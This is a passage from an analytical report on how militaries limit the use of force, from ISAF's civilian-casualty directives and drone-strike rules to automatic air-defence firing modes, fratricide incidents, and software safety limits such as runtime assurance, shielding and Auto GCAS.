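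Total civilian casualties caused by ISAF stayed roughly level, because more civilians were dying in ground operations. By 2010 the largest cause was "escalation of force", in which soldiers at a checkpoint or in a convoy warn an approaching person and then shoot if he does not stop. The team examined 43 such incidents and found clear hostile intent from the outset in only four. A separate order against warning shots may have made the problem worse. Commanders in southern Afghanistan believed it left soldiers fewer options before using lethal fire.

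War on the Rocks' *Civilian Lives and the Fate of Campaigns* reports that civilian deaths caused by ISAF had fallen 69% by 2012. Shortland's *Recounting the Dead* also found a decline between 2010 and 2013, but it depended on whether ISAF was using air power or ground troops. Neither finding isolates the effect of McChrystal's directive, because his successors issued their own directives and troops became better trained and equipped.

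#### What soldiers objected to

Most of the soldiers and marines whom the team pressed for details complained of delay. They expected to get air support but feared it would come too late, because pilots now asked whether civilians were present and who had identified the target. Others said that breaking off a fight let the enemy regroup and attack their comrades later. One soldier compared the troops to lions that the army had fed raw meat and then caged. The directive also called for troops to inspect the damage after a strike, which gave the Taliban a predictable place for an ambush. Some units would not start a mission if they could not inspect the site afterwards.

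Disagreement with the directive was strongest below the rank of captain, among people more likely to be under fire than those who wrote the rules. Senior officers mostly thought it prompted troops to consider alternatives. Marines in the south told the team that the directive had stopped only air and artillery fire that troops wanted but did not need. Some Afghans also objected, and urged American units to make attacks that higher headquarters had refused because of the risk to civilians.

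#### Extra caution at lower levels

The directive itself caused some of these difficulties. Troops lost the chance to bomb certain compounds, spent time answering questions and had to return to places they had attacked. Officers lower down caused others. One army brigade required a senior officer in an operations centre to clear every bomb or missile released from an aircraft, so no one below battalion level could approve an attack. An air commander gave his crews five further questions to consider, and some airmen found these more restrictive than the directive. In one operations centre, staff cheered when they heard that an aircraft had a 2,000-pound bomb, because several smaller ones had failed. An officer who had not been following the fight took the cheering for bloodlust and ordered a 500-pound bomb instead.

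Soldiers also believed that the directive imposed restrictions it did not contain. With the support of village elders, one unit attacked an empty compound that insurgents had occupied, believing that this violated the directive, which in fact permitted it. On 8 September 2009 insurgents trapped American and Afghan troops in the village of Ganjgal, and five Americans died there or later of their wounds. The survivors believed that the directive had denied them air support, but it specifically permitted force in such circumstances, and an army investigation blamed a breakdown in communications at the unit's higher headquarters.

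Small restrictions added at several levels of command can have a large combined effect. Suppose a rule permits 100 strikes, and each of four levels refuses a tenth of the requests that reach it, to be safe. Only about 66 strikes would go ahead, though no level would have refused more than ten. Each officer also has a reason to refuse, since a strike that kills civilians may bring an investigation.

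In August 2010, General David Petraeus, who succeeded McChrystal, issued a version of the directive that barred subordinate commanders from adding restrictions without his approval. The change addressed written restrictions but could do little about delays caused by officers who were slow to answer the radio.

#### Friendly losses and later attacks

If restraint led to more soldiers' deaths, the increase should have appeared in firefights, when troops most needed air and artillery support. War on the Rocks reports that the rate of troop deaths in ground engagements fell by 7% between 2006, before the first directive, and 2012. This counts against the claim that the limits caused a large and lasting rise in losses. But comparing two years cannot rule out that the limits caused some deaths, because better armour and faster medical evacuation were saving more of the wounded over the same period.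 Troops might also have broken off fights sooner, which would have lowered the death rate per engagement but left alive insurgents who later planted roadside bombs.

The argument for restraint was that killing civilians creates more insurgents. Luke Condra, Joseph Felter, Radha Iyengar and Jacob Shapiro tested it in *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (2010), using ISAF records of about 4,000 civilian casualties over 15 months. They compared districts that had similar trends in violence until ISAF harmed civilians in one of them. A typical incident caused two civilian casualties and led to about six more violent incidents in an average-sized district over the next six weeks. Attacks did not rise elsewhere, which suggests that the increase came from local revenge rather than propaganda.

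They found no similar effect in Iraq. But Condra and Shapiro (2012), using more detailed Iraqi data, later found that attacks rose after coalition forces killed civilians and fell after insurgents did. Shaver and Shapiro (2016), in *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing*, found a possible reason in declassified records of tips to coalition forces. Iraqis gave more information after insurgents killed civilians and less after coalition forces did, and a patrol that receives fewer warnings is more likely to drive over a bomb.

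Jason Lyall reached a different conclusion about Afghanistan in *Bombing to Lose?*, which covers almost 23,000 airstrikes and low passes meant to frighten insurgents between 2006 and 2011. Insurgent attacks increased for at least 90 days after an airstrike, and civilian deaths made little difference to the increase. He suggests that insurgents hit back to protect their reputation. If Lyall is right, bombing less often would still have reduced attacks, but choosing targets more carefully would not have helped much.

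None of these researchers could assign restraint at random, so the districts where ISAF harmed civilians may already have been heading for heavier fighting in ways that past violence did not reveal. They estimated the effect of harming civilians, not of the directive, which also let some insurgents escape. Nobody has counted the later attacks by those insurgents, which a full account would subtract from any the directive prevented. The evidence therefore gives commanders a military reason to avoid killing civilians, but does not show how strict the rule should be.

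### Strikes outside war zones

In May 2013, Barack Obama set rules for drone strikes and raids against terrorists in places such as Yemen and Somalia, outside what the government called areas of active hostilities. Later presidents have loosened the rules, tightened them and loosened them again.

| Rules | Who approves | Who may be a target | Protection of civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama, 2013 | Senior officials from several agencies review each named target, and the president decides if they disagree | People who pose a continuing, imminent threat to Americans | Near certainty that none will be hurt |
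| Trump, 2017 | Commanders, within plans for each country | Members of certain groups, without that individual test | Near certainty, but a lower standard for adult men in some countries |
| Biden, 2022 | The president, for most named targets | People who pose a continuing, imminent threat to Americans | Near certainty that none will be hurt |
| Trump, 2025 | Commanders, for more strikes | A wider range of people than in 2022 | Not announced with the change |

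Commanders objected mainly to how long approval took. A terrorist leader might stay in one place for an hour, and drones and special forces had to wait nearby while officials in Washington reviewed the plan. Auchenbach describes the same strain under "policy by CONOP". In March 2017 General Thomas Waldhauser, who led US forces in Africa, asked for more flexibility and faster decisions in Somalia. Within days, Trump agreed to treat parts of the country as an area of active hostilities, which exempted them from Obama's rules. Waldhauser said he would not turn Somalia into a "free-fire zone".

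US Africa Command reported 35 strikes in Somalia in 2017 and 63 in 2019. The looser rules evidently gave commanders new options, but the increase may also reflect a decision to fight harder, which would have produced more strikes under almost any rules. Despite the strikes, al-Shabaab, the main target, still controlled much of the countryside at the end of the decade.

The effect on civilians is harder to measure. In 2016 the Obama administration said that 473 strikes outside areas of active hostilities between 2009 and 2015 had killed between 64 and 116 non-combatants. Independent groups gave much higher figures. The official total combines the years before and after the 2013 rules, so it cannot show whether the rules saved lives.

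Biden restored central approval but granted standing authority where he thought speed mattered. In May 2022 he approved a request to target about a dozen al-Shabaab leaders without a new decision on each. His rules also made an exception for strikes in defence of partner forces, so an American commander could respond quickly when Somali troops came under attack. The policy kept tight control over planned killings while allowing commanders more discretion in a firefight, where delay is more dangerous.

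Hegseth relaxed Biden's limits in February 2025, and American forces carried out more strikes in Somalia that year than in any previous year. From September they also attacked boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific that the administration said were smuggling drugs. These attacks had killed more than 100 people by the end of the year. NBC News reported in November 2025 that the senior military lawyer at US Southern Command, which is responsible for Latin America, had questioned whether they were legal.

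## Automatic firing modes in air and missile defence

A warship's crew may have less than a minute to stop a missile and may lose the ship if they fail, whereas officials in Washington could spend an hour reviewing a drone strike in Somalia and, at worst, lose the target. Armed forces therefore gave machines discretion to fire in air defence before almost anywhere else, although naval mines and homing torpedoes are older. Most limits on air defence weapons are set in advance, because an attack leaves little time to consult anyone.

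### SAGE

The US Air Force's Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE), which entered service in 1958, used computers for much of the work of air defence but did not let them decide to fire. Radar stations sent their readings by telephone line to large computers, which combined them into one picture of the sky. An officer selected an unknown aircraft on a screen and assigned a weapon to it. The computer then calculated the interception and could steer a fighter through its autopilot or guide a Bomarc missile towards the target.

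Soviet bombers would have taken hours to cross the Arctic, so operators had time to decide how to respond. Anti-ship missiles left much less time. In October 1967 Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with Soviet-made missiles, and over the next two decades the US Navy fitted its ships with defences that could fire automatically.

### How crews limit automatic fire

Commanders set a weapons-control status for all the air defences in an area. Under "weapons free", crews may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly, including aircraft they cannot identify. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at something they have identified as hostile. Under "weapons hold", they may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order.

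Crews identify aircraft partly by radio. An identification friend or foe (IFF) system sends a coded signal, and a friendly aircraft's transponder replies. An aircraft that doesn't reply may be an enemy, an airliner or a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder, so computers also use its speed, height and course, and whether it is keeping to an agreed corridor. On Patriot, the US Army's main air-defence missile system, the computers display the result as icons on the operators' screen, according to MIT Technology Review.

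Crews on ships with Aegis, the combat system of American cruisers and destroyers, can write rules for when it fires automatically. A rule might cover only objects that approach from the north, below 100 metres, faster than 600 metres per second and without returning a friendly identification signal. Crews prepare such rules in advance and activate them when needed, according to *Army of None* (2018) by Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official. A separate switch can stop the ship from launching anything.

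The firing mode determines what a person must do once a target meets the conditions. In a manual mode, an operator selects the target and fires. John Hawley, a psychologist who began working with Patriot in the late 1970s, wrote for the Washington research centre CNAS (2017) that the system has only a semi-automatic and an automatic mode. In semi-automatic mode, the computer recommends targets and the operator orders each engagement. In automatic mode, the system fires unless the operator stops it, which makes it an operator-supervised weapon. Crews can also combine the two, using automatic mode for ballistic missiles and semi-automatic mode for aircraft.

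Human supervision is least effective with close-in guns such as Phalanx, which fires 3,000 rounds a minute at missiles within about a mile of the ship, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark's Failure to Detect Missile*. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers that mile in just over five seconds. The crew therefore controls the gun mainly by deciding whether to switch it to automatic, and in which directions. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the American battleship *Missouri* released a cloud of metal strips to confuse enemy radar. The Phalanx on a nearby frigate, the *Jarrett*, was in automatic mode and fired at the cloud, and several rounds hit the *Missouri*.

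### A time budget

An invented example shows when a person has time to approve a shot. Suppose a ship's radar antenna is about 20 metres above the water and a missile is approaching at a height of 3 metres. The curve of the earth hides the missile until it is about 25.5 kilometres away. The defenders must hit it by the time it is 5 kilometres away, so they have only as long as it takes to fly 20.5 kilometres. The radar takes 8 seconds to form a track, which is a set of readings sufficient to establish the missile's course and speed. The interceptor takes 5.6 seconds to reach the missile.

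| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time to cover 20.5 km | 68.3 s | 24.1 s |
| Less 8 s for the track and 5.6 s for the interceptor | 54.7 s left to decide | 10.5 s left to decide |
| Less a 15-second approval | 39.7 s to spare | 4.5 s too late |

An interceptor launched 4.5 seconds late would meet the faster missile about 3 kilometres from the ship, less than four seconds before impact. In this example, a 15-second approval is fast enough only against missiles slower than about 715 metres per second, roughly twice the speed of sound.

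A limit on sector or speed is entered beforehand, so it uses none of this time. A commander could therefore allow automatic fire only at objects faster than 700 metres per second and require approval for anything slower. Airliners cruise at about 250 metres per second, so this limit would protect them as long as the radar measured their speed correctly. But approval can also fail against slow missiles if several arrive together. An officer who takes 15 seconds over each missile can approve only three in the 55 seconds available.

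Earlier warning can also give people time to approve a shot. If an aircraft's radar detected the faster missile 50 kilometres away, the crew would have about 39 seconds to decide instead of 10. A government that wants people to approve each shot may therefore have to pay for better sensors.

### USS *Stark*, 1987

On 17 May 1987, during the Iran–Iraq War, an Iraqi fighter fired two Exocet missiles at the American frigate *Stark* in the Persian Gulf. The *Stark* fired no weapons, and both missiles hit it, killing 37 sailors.

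The captain did not need permission to defend the ship. The rules of engagement included the sentence "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack," according to the investigation report, which the U.S. Navy (2018) released with many passages blacked out. Under these rules, captains were to question an approaching aircraft and take stronger steps if it did not answer. Intelligence officers had also warned the ship about indiscriminate Iraqi attacks.

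The crew had tracked the fighter on radar for about eight minutes before the first missile hit. When the fighter was 43 nautical miles away, an operator asked to send a warning, and the officer in charge of the ship's defence told him to wait. The fighter then turned towards the *Stark*, but nobody noticed for about two minutes. By that time the pilot was firing his first missile and the captain had gone to his cabin. The weapons-control post was empty, and the Phalanx operator had gone to the toilet. A lookout reported an incoming missile, but his report did not reach the officer in charge.

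The Stark's Phalanx gun was on stand-by throughout the attack. The captain, Glenn Brindel, told reporters that he normally kept it in manual mode because in automatic it might shoot at harmless low-flying aircraft, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*. An unnamed source in the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning* said that crews could program the gun to look only for objects moving as fast as a missile. If so, Brindel could have used automatic mode with less danger to aircraft. But automatic mode alone might not have saved the ship, because the gun had intermittently failed a test and the crew never turned the ship to give it a clear field of fire.

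Brindel later blamed the Stark's radars and electronics, but admitted "deficiencies in the watch" (Los Angeles Times, *Stark's Skipper Blames Faulty Radar*). The investigators concluded that the combat system could have defended the ship if the crew had used it properly. Their view is more convincing, because the radar showed the fighter early enough for the crew to warn it, turn the ship and man the weapons. An Exocet flies at roughly 300 metres per second, so an approval that took 15 seconds would still have been fast enough. Brindel and his weapons officer received reprimands and left the Navy.

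The Pentagon then revised the rules to emphasise that captains did not have to wait for an enemy to fire first. In September 1987 it reissued a notice warning aircraft in the Gulf to identify themselves. The old rules had already allowed captains to act first, so the revision mainly changed what captains thought their superiors expected.

### USS *Vincennes*, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's air force also used, while the cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) found that just over seven minutes passed between the radar's first detection and the decision to fire. The captain, Will Rogers, knew of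 a possible threat for less than four of those minutes.

Aegis correctly recorded the airliner climbing through about 12,000 feet at 380 knots and sending a civilian-type code. But an operator had once picked up a code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and the crew labelled the airliner an F-14. The code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground, because the operator's equipment kept querying the area around the airfield until he adjusted it by hand. Several crew members then reported that the airliner was descending and speeding up, although their own screens showed it climbing. Medical officers suggested that, under stress, the crew had interpreted the information to fit the attack they expected.

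The machine also contributed, because its large shared screens did not show altitude in real time. Rogers relied on what his officers told him, and the officer advising him did not check the display in front of him. Another officer called out that the aircraft might be commercial. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge this, but no one resolved the question.

Rogers sought approval from the task force commander's staff, telling them he would fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away unless it turned back. They told him to warn it first. The crew sent repeated warnings and got no reply, and Rogers fired at about 10 miles. The commander had agreed to the attack but had no independent information and no time to verify the cruiser's mistaken identification. Case-by-case approval therefore gave little protection.

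William Fogarty, the admiral who led the investigation, thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on Aegis data. But automatic mode might still have shot down the airliner. Before anyone called it an F-14, an operator had followed standing instructions and entered it as "unknown, assumed enemy". If a rule had let the ship fire automatically at any aircraft with that label within ten miles, the ship would still have shot down the airliner.

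The rules revised after the attack on the *Stark* also put pressure on Rogers to act early, and Fogarty cited the memory of that attack as a factor. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, judged that Rogers had acted reasonably and put most of the blame on Iran. In 1992 Crowe acknowledged on television that the *Vincennes* had been in Iranian waters, which weakened his argument. The defence secretary withdrew the only letter of censure, which had gone to the officer advising Rogers on air defence.

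Crowe and the investigators recommended clearer displays, including one showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and a stronger role for the officer who coordinated air defence. The Navy later paid for a long research programme on decisions under stress. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million.

### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado in March and an American F/A-18 in April, killing three airmen. In a third incident, an American F-16 pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it, but nobody died. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the defence secretary, reviewed all three incidents.

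The board judged Patriot a substantial success against its intended targets. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same month, and Patriot shot down two of the aircraft, only one for every 20,500 sorties. But those two made up 18% of Patriot's eleven engagements, a proportion the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. When friendly aircraft greatly outnumber enemy missiles, even rare mistakes can account for a large share of engagements.

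Patriot had no general air-defence role in the war, but the rules of engagement let crews defend themselves against missiles that home in on radar. The computer classified the Tornado as one of these missiles, so the crew treated the shot as self-defence. British investigators found that the computer's settings were too broad, because they covered many types of radar-seeking missile from around the world rather than only those that were a threat in Iraq. The Tornado's IFF was not working, and the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide.

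The F/A-18's loss shows how a firing mode can change the effect of an order. The computer had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. In Scharre's account, headquarters told the battery to make its launchers ready but did not order it to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

Training made both mistakes more likely. In a briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and lost some of their skill at tracking aircraft. The Defense Science Board said that crews had also learned to trust the software, which encouraged automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's answer too readily. Batteries also had poor links to other radars that might have corrected their errors.

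Crews still had a reason to use automatic mode. Teaching slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) compare thousands of possible deaths from a missile that gets through with fewer than ten from shooting down a friendly aircraft. If the figures are 1,000 and 10, firing minimises expected deaths whenever the chance that the target is a missile exceeds about 1%. This supports automatic fire against a chemical warhead aimed at a crowded base, but the argument is much weaker for a battery defending itself, because the missile might kill only a few people.

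The Defense Science Board called for more operator control, with changes to software, displays and training. It also called for reliable identification friend or foe (IFF) and protected corridors for returning aircraft. By the end of 2004 the Army had made some changes to Patriot's hardware, software and tactics. But more operator control helps only if operators can judge what they see, and Hawley wrote in 2017 that the human side of automation was often the hardest to fix.

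### The Red Sea, Ukraine and Kuwait since 2024

Recent fighting has provided evidence both for keeping automatic defences and for limiting them. In January 2024 the American destroyer *Gravely* used Phalanx to shoot down a cruise missile that Yemen's Houthi movement had fired at shipping in the Red Sea. American officials told reporters that the missile had come within about a mile of the ship, where only a close-in weapon such as Phalanx could still stop it.

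In February the German frigate *Hessen* fired two missiles at an American Reaper drone in the same waters, and both missed. The German defence ministry said the crew had first tried and failed to establish whose drone it was. A Reaper is slow, so the crew lacked information rather than time.

On 22 December 2024, the American cruiser *Gettysburg* fired missiles at two F/A-18s from its own carrier group within about a minute, according to Seck (2025), in *Five minutes of chaos*. It shot one down and narrowly missed the other, and everyone survived. The crew had mistaken the jets for Houthi cruise missiles, and targeted a third friendly aircraft without firing, according to a Business Insider report reposted by Ubiratã Online.

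TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reported that the group had been in the Red Sea for only seven days and that the Houthis had just attacked it with drones and missiles. The Navy blamed too little joint training, poor cohesion in the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning people did not challenge a wrong decision firmly enough (quoted in Janes). Seck adds that equipment had failed. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reported that officials called the shooting preventable despite the pressure of combat.

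A speed limit might not have helped the *Gettysburg*, because a jet and a subsonic cruise missile can fly at similar speeds. A protected corridor for aircraft returning to the carrier would have been more useful if the crew had known where it was and the pilots had stayed in it.

The evidence from Ukraine is less certain. In August 2024, Ukraine's air force lost an F-16 and its pilot during a Russian missile and drone attack. A member of parliament, Mariana Bezuhla, said a Patriot had shot the plane down. The president dismissed the air force commander a few days later, but officials had not confirmed her claim.

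Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026, during Iranian attacks with aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered* (Ryan) quotes a US Central Command statement that all six crew members ejected safely. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reported in September that the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, also counts the jets as friendly-fire losses. Central Command's first statement did not identify the weapon or its firing mode, so it does not show whether a person or a machine made the mistake.

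## Limits written into a weapon's software

The crew of an Aegis ship or a Patriot battery can change the limits on automatic fire and watch the results. Nobody can do this for a munition searching beyond radio range, so its limits must be written into its software before launch. Before formal development of such a weapon, senior officials must check that its design meets the Department of Defense's requirement that it finish its engagement within a set time and area, or else stop or prompt the operator for input.

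### From an order to code

Engineers have to turn each part of an order into a test that a computer can run many times a second. Suppose an order lets a group of drones destroy up to two rocket launchers inside a marked square before 14:00.

| Limit in the order | What the software checks | How the check can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted area | Whether the drone and its target are inside a set of coordinates | False satellite signals give the drone the wrong position |
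| Time window | Whether an attack begun now would end before 14:00 | Civilians arrive before the deadline |
| Target class | Whether the sensor image is similar enough to a rocket launcher | A lorry or a decoy looks like one |
| Number of engagements | How many attacks the drones have begun | Drones without a link cannot share a count |
| Lost link | How long ago the last valid signal arrived | An enemy jams the link on purpose |

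Some of these limits depend on one another. If ten drones are allowed a total of two attacks, they need a communications link to coordinate which of them will attack. Without the link, the commander has to give permission to two specific drones before launch, and those two may be in the wrong part of the square when a launcher appears.

The order must also state what a drone does when it loses its link. It could fly home, circle, land, or carry on under the same limits. The directive gives two remedies for a weapon that reaches a limit, stopping or asking, but a drone without a link can only stop. The 2012 version of the directive also stated that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform must not pick new targets after losing contact. The 2023 version omits that sentence, but a weapon intended to pick its own targets would count as autonomous and generally need senior review.

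### Runtime assurance and shielding

A modern drone's main software may be too complicated for anyone to prove that it will always obey a limit. Runtime assurance adds a second, simpler program that checks each command before it takes effect. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains that engineers then need to verify only the simple program, whether the commands come from a neural network or a human pilot. They do not have to verify it again each time the main software changes.

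The checking program must act before the drone reaches the boundary. Suppose a small drone can slow down by 5 metres per second every second. If it is 40 metres from the edge of its permitted area and flying straight towards it, the fastest speed from which it can stop in time is √(2 × 5 × 40), or 20 metres per second. At 30 metres per second, it is still inside the area but cannot stop before leaving it. Engineers therefore define a safe set, the combinations of position and speed from which the drone can stay inside indefinitely.

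Let x be the drone's position and speed, u* the command that the main controller wants, and A(x) all the commands that keep the drone in the safe set. The filter sends

u = the command in A(x) with the smallest value of ‖u − u*‖².

If u* is in A(x), the smallest value is zero and the command passes through unchanged. If the main controller commands 25 metres per second at 40 metres from the edge, the filter reduces this to 20. An older design, the Simplex architecture, instead switches to a backup controller, which might brake as hard as it can. Switching is more abrupt but easier to verify. The first industry standard for runtime assurance in unmanned aircraft used this design.

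Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, applied a similar idea to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. They call the checking program a shield. To build one, they treat the system and its surroundings as opponents in a game and let the surroundings make any move that a model of them permits. W is the set of states from which the system can always avoid breaking the rule. If the learner proposes action a,

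shield's output = a, if a leads to a state in W; otherwise a′, another action that does.

One example is a water tank that holds 100 litres. The valve can let in two litres a second and, once open, must stay open for three seconds. To prevent an overflow, the shield forbids opening the valve when the tank contains more than 93 litres.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield interferes as rarely as possible, provided W contains every state from which the system can always keep the rule. The shield then blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the model, the action could lead to a violation that no later choice could prevent. If the model is too cautious, the shield will block harmless actions, and if the model is wrong, the guarantee fails. The shield may replace a forbidden action with any safe one unless the learner ranks the actions, whereas the filter that picks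 the nearest command also keeps each correction as small as possible.

Engineers often cannot calculate the largest safe set, so they use a smaller one. For example, they might ban the drone from coming within 90 metres of the edge, the distance it needs to stop from 30 metres per second. This would put about 15% of a square area of 5 square kilometres out of bounds, even though the drone could fly there safely at lower speeds.

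Choosing the nearest permitted action makes sense for steering but could be disastrous for firing. If the main controller selects a target vehicle just outside the square, the nearest permitted action might be to attack a different vehicle just inside it. When an attack is forbidden, the weapon should always hold fire instead.

Researchers are now trying to loosen the assumptions about the model. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, designed shields that adapt. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on work about systems that observe only part of their surroundings or whose behaviour engineers do not fully know. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) deals with limits that a system must keep with a certain probability. Civilians who accepted such a limit for a weapon would have to choose the probability.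 A drone with a 99.9% chance of staying inside its area on each flight would leave it on about one flight in 1,000.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The US Air Force has used a filter of this kind for years, though it overrides pilots and does not control firing. Its automatic ground-collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, takes control of a fighter that is about to hit the ground. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out while turning his F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds. The system recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

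The computer continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began at that moment, and compares this path with a stored map of the terrain. It starts the recovery when the path would touch the terrain or a small buffer above it. The F-16 always recovers by rolling until its wings are level and then pulling up at 5 g. A single manoeuvre is easier to verify than many, and pilots already knew this one from their training.

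Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* lists the designers' three rules for the system in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Under the first rule, the system must not endanger the aircraft or its pilot, and it stays inactive if equipment it relies on has failed. The second rule leaves pilots free to fly low, attack ground targets and keep close formation. They can also choose a smaller buffer or turn the system off.

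The collision-avoidance system ranks preventing collisions last among its priorities. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which introduces an open-source version for other aircraft, explains that pilots who experience constant unnecessary automatic recoveries will switch the system off and have no protection. One pilot told researchers that even a single false recovery would probably have this effect. In 1995, engineers tested what pilots would tolerate by having them dive at the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. The engineers concluded that a recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. According to Shapiro, testing ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure.

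Published counts of the aircraft and pilots saved by automatic ground collision avoidance differ slightly. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives the highest total for the F-16, 12 aircraft and 13 pilots since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* counts 12 F-16s and three F-22s. In May 2026, the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* reported that the F-16 system was still being expanded and upgraded, but gave no new total.

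These counts come from the system's maker and its user, and a pilot might have recovered without the system's help. Popular Science's *Two fighter pilots passed out over Nevada last year* reports that the Air Force Safety Center examined this possibility for two incidents there in 2020. The Center said both pilots woke during the recovery and helped fly it, but would have been too late on their own.

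Auto GCAS is good evidence that software can enforce a physical limit without interfering with the pilot. It is weaker evidence for limits on weapons, because the ground doesn't move and nobody disguises it. In uncertain cases, Auto GCAS does nothing and leaves the pilot in control. A drone's area limit should instead stop it from firing when it loses its position, since otherwise it could fire anywhere. But an enemy could then stop it from firing by jamming satellite navigation.

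Someone also has to rank the limits in case they conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and also about to cross a geofence, a boundary it is programmed not to cross. If separate programs handle the two dangers, the aircraft may avoid the ground first and cross the boundary as it climbs. A single program could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but would cost more and take longer to develop. For an unarmed aircraft over a training range, crossing the boundary may not matter. Along a frontier like the one between North Vietnam and China in the 1960s, civilians might rather lose the drone than let it cross, and they would need to tell the engineers that.

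### How much an area limit helps

An area limit protects civilians mainly by reducing the number of things that a weapon could mistake for a target. Suppose there are two civilian vehicles per square kilometre, and the software mistakes 1% of those it examines for rocket launchers. If the weapon can attack repeatedly,

expected wrongful attacks = vehicles per square kilometre × area × false-target rate.

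Searching 50 square kilometres gives 2 × 50 × 0.01 = 1 expected wrongful attack, while searching 5 square kilometres gives 0.1. If the mistakes are independent, searching the smaller area reduces the chance of at least one wrongful attack from 63% to about 10%.

Limiting the weapon to a smaller area means it will miss any target outside that area. Suppose one real launcher is somewhere in the 50 square kilometres, and the weapon destroys it 90% of the time if it searches the right place.

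| Area searched | Expected wrongful attacks | Chance of destroying the launcher |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 square km | 1 | 90% |
| 5 square km chosen at random | 0.1 | 9% |
| 5 square km with a 60% chance of containing the launcher | 0.1 | 54% |

Shrinking the area at random cuts the benefit and the harm by the same proportion, so there are still about 1.1 wrongful attacks for each launcher destroyed. Using good intelligence to choose the smaller area lowers the figure to about 0.2. A tight area limit therefore gives up much less of the weapon's benefit when the commander knows roughly where the enemy is. When commanders complain that a small area makes a weapon useless, better reconnaissance may help them more than a larger area.

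A launcher in the middle of the 5-square-kilometre box could drive out of it in just over two minutes at 30 kilometres an hour, so intelligence about its position is soon out of date. Meanwhile, if 20 more civilian vehicles enter the box each hour, the weapon will have examined 50 after two hours instead of the original 10, and the expected number of wrongful attacks rises from 0.1 to 0.5.

A limit of one attack would prevent a series of mistakes, but the weapon might use its one attack on a lorry and have none left for the launcher. The 1% rate is also only as accurate as the tests that produced it. If local farmers drive lorries that look like launchers and the true rate is 10%, the small box has the same expected number of wrongful attacks as the large box at 1%.

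### What software cannot check

Software can measure position, time and the number of attacks, and engineers can estimate how large the errors will be, but target class is harder to check. Runtime assurance works well when the check is much simpler than the software it checks, such as comparing coordinates with a boundary. To check whether a vehicle really is a launcher, the monitor would need an image classifier about as complicated as the one it supervised. If both used the same camera and similar training data, they would probably make the same mistakes.

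The law of war also depends on facts that may not be visible. Civilians are protected from attack unless they are taking a direct part in the fighting, and a man with a rifle might be a fighter or a farmer guarding his animals. Soldiers who surrender may raise their hands, wave a cloth or climb out of a vehicle, and an enemy could imitate any fixed signal that the software recognised. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. That advantage can vanish within minutes. Destroying a bridge may achieve little once an enemy column has crossed it, though the bridge looks the same on camera.

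Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the best-known attempt to put such rules into software. His "ethical governor", developed with US Army funding and described in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), sits between the weapon and the software that proposes attacks. It allows an attack only if no prohibition applies and at least one of the robot's orders requires it. It then searches for the weapon and aim point that would achieve the military purpose with the least harm to civilians, and blocks the attack if the harm would still be too great.

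One of Arkin's examples came from Afghanistan in 2006, when an American drone filmed about 190 suspected Taliban fighters at a funeral. American forces did not attack because the rules of engagement prohibited strikes on cemeteries. Arkin's governor blocked a similar attack in simulation, but this was an easy case because a cemetery can be marked on a map. The simulation also supplied information about targets and civilians that a real robot would have to determine itself.

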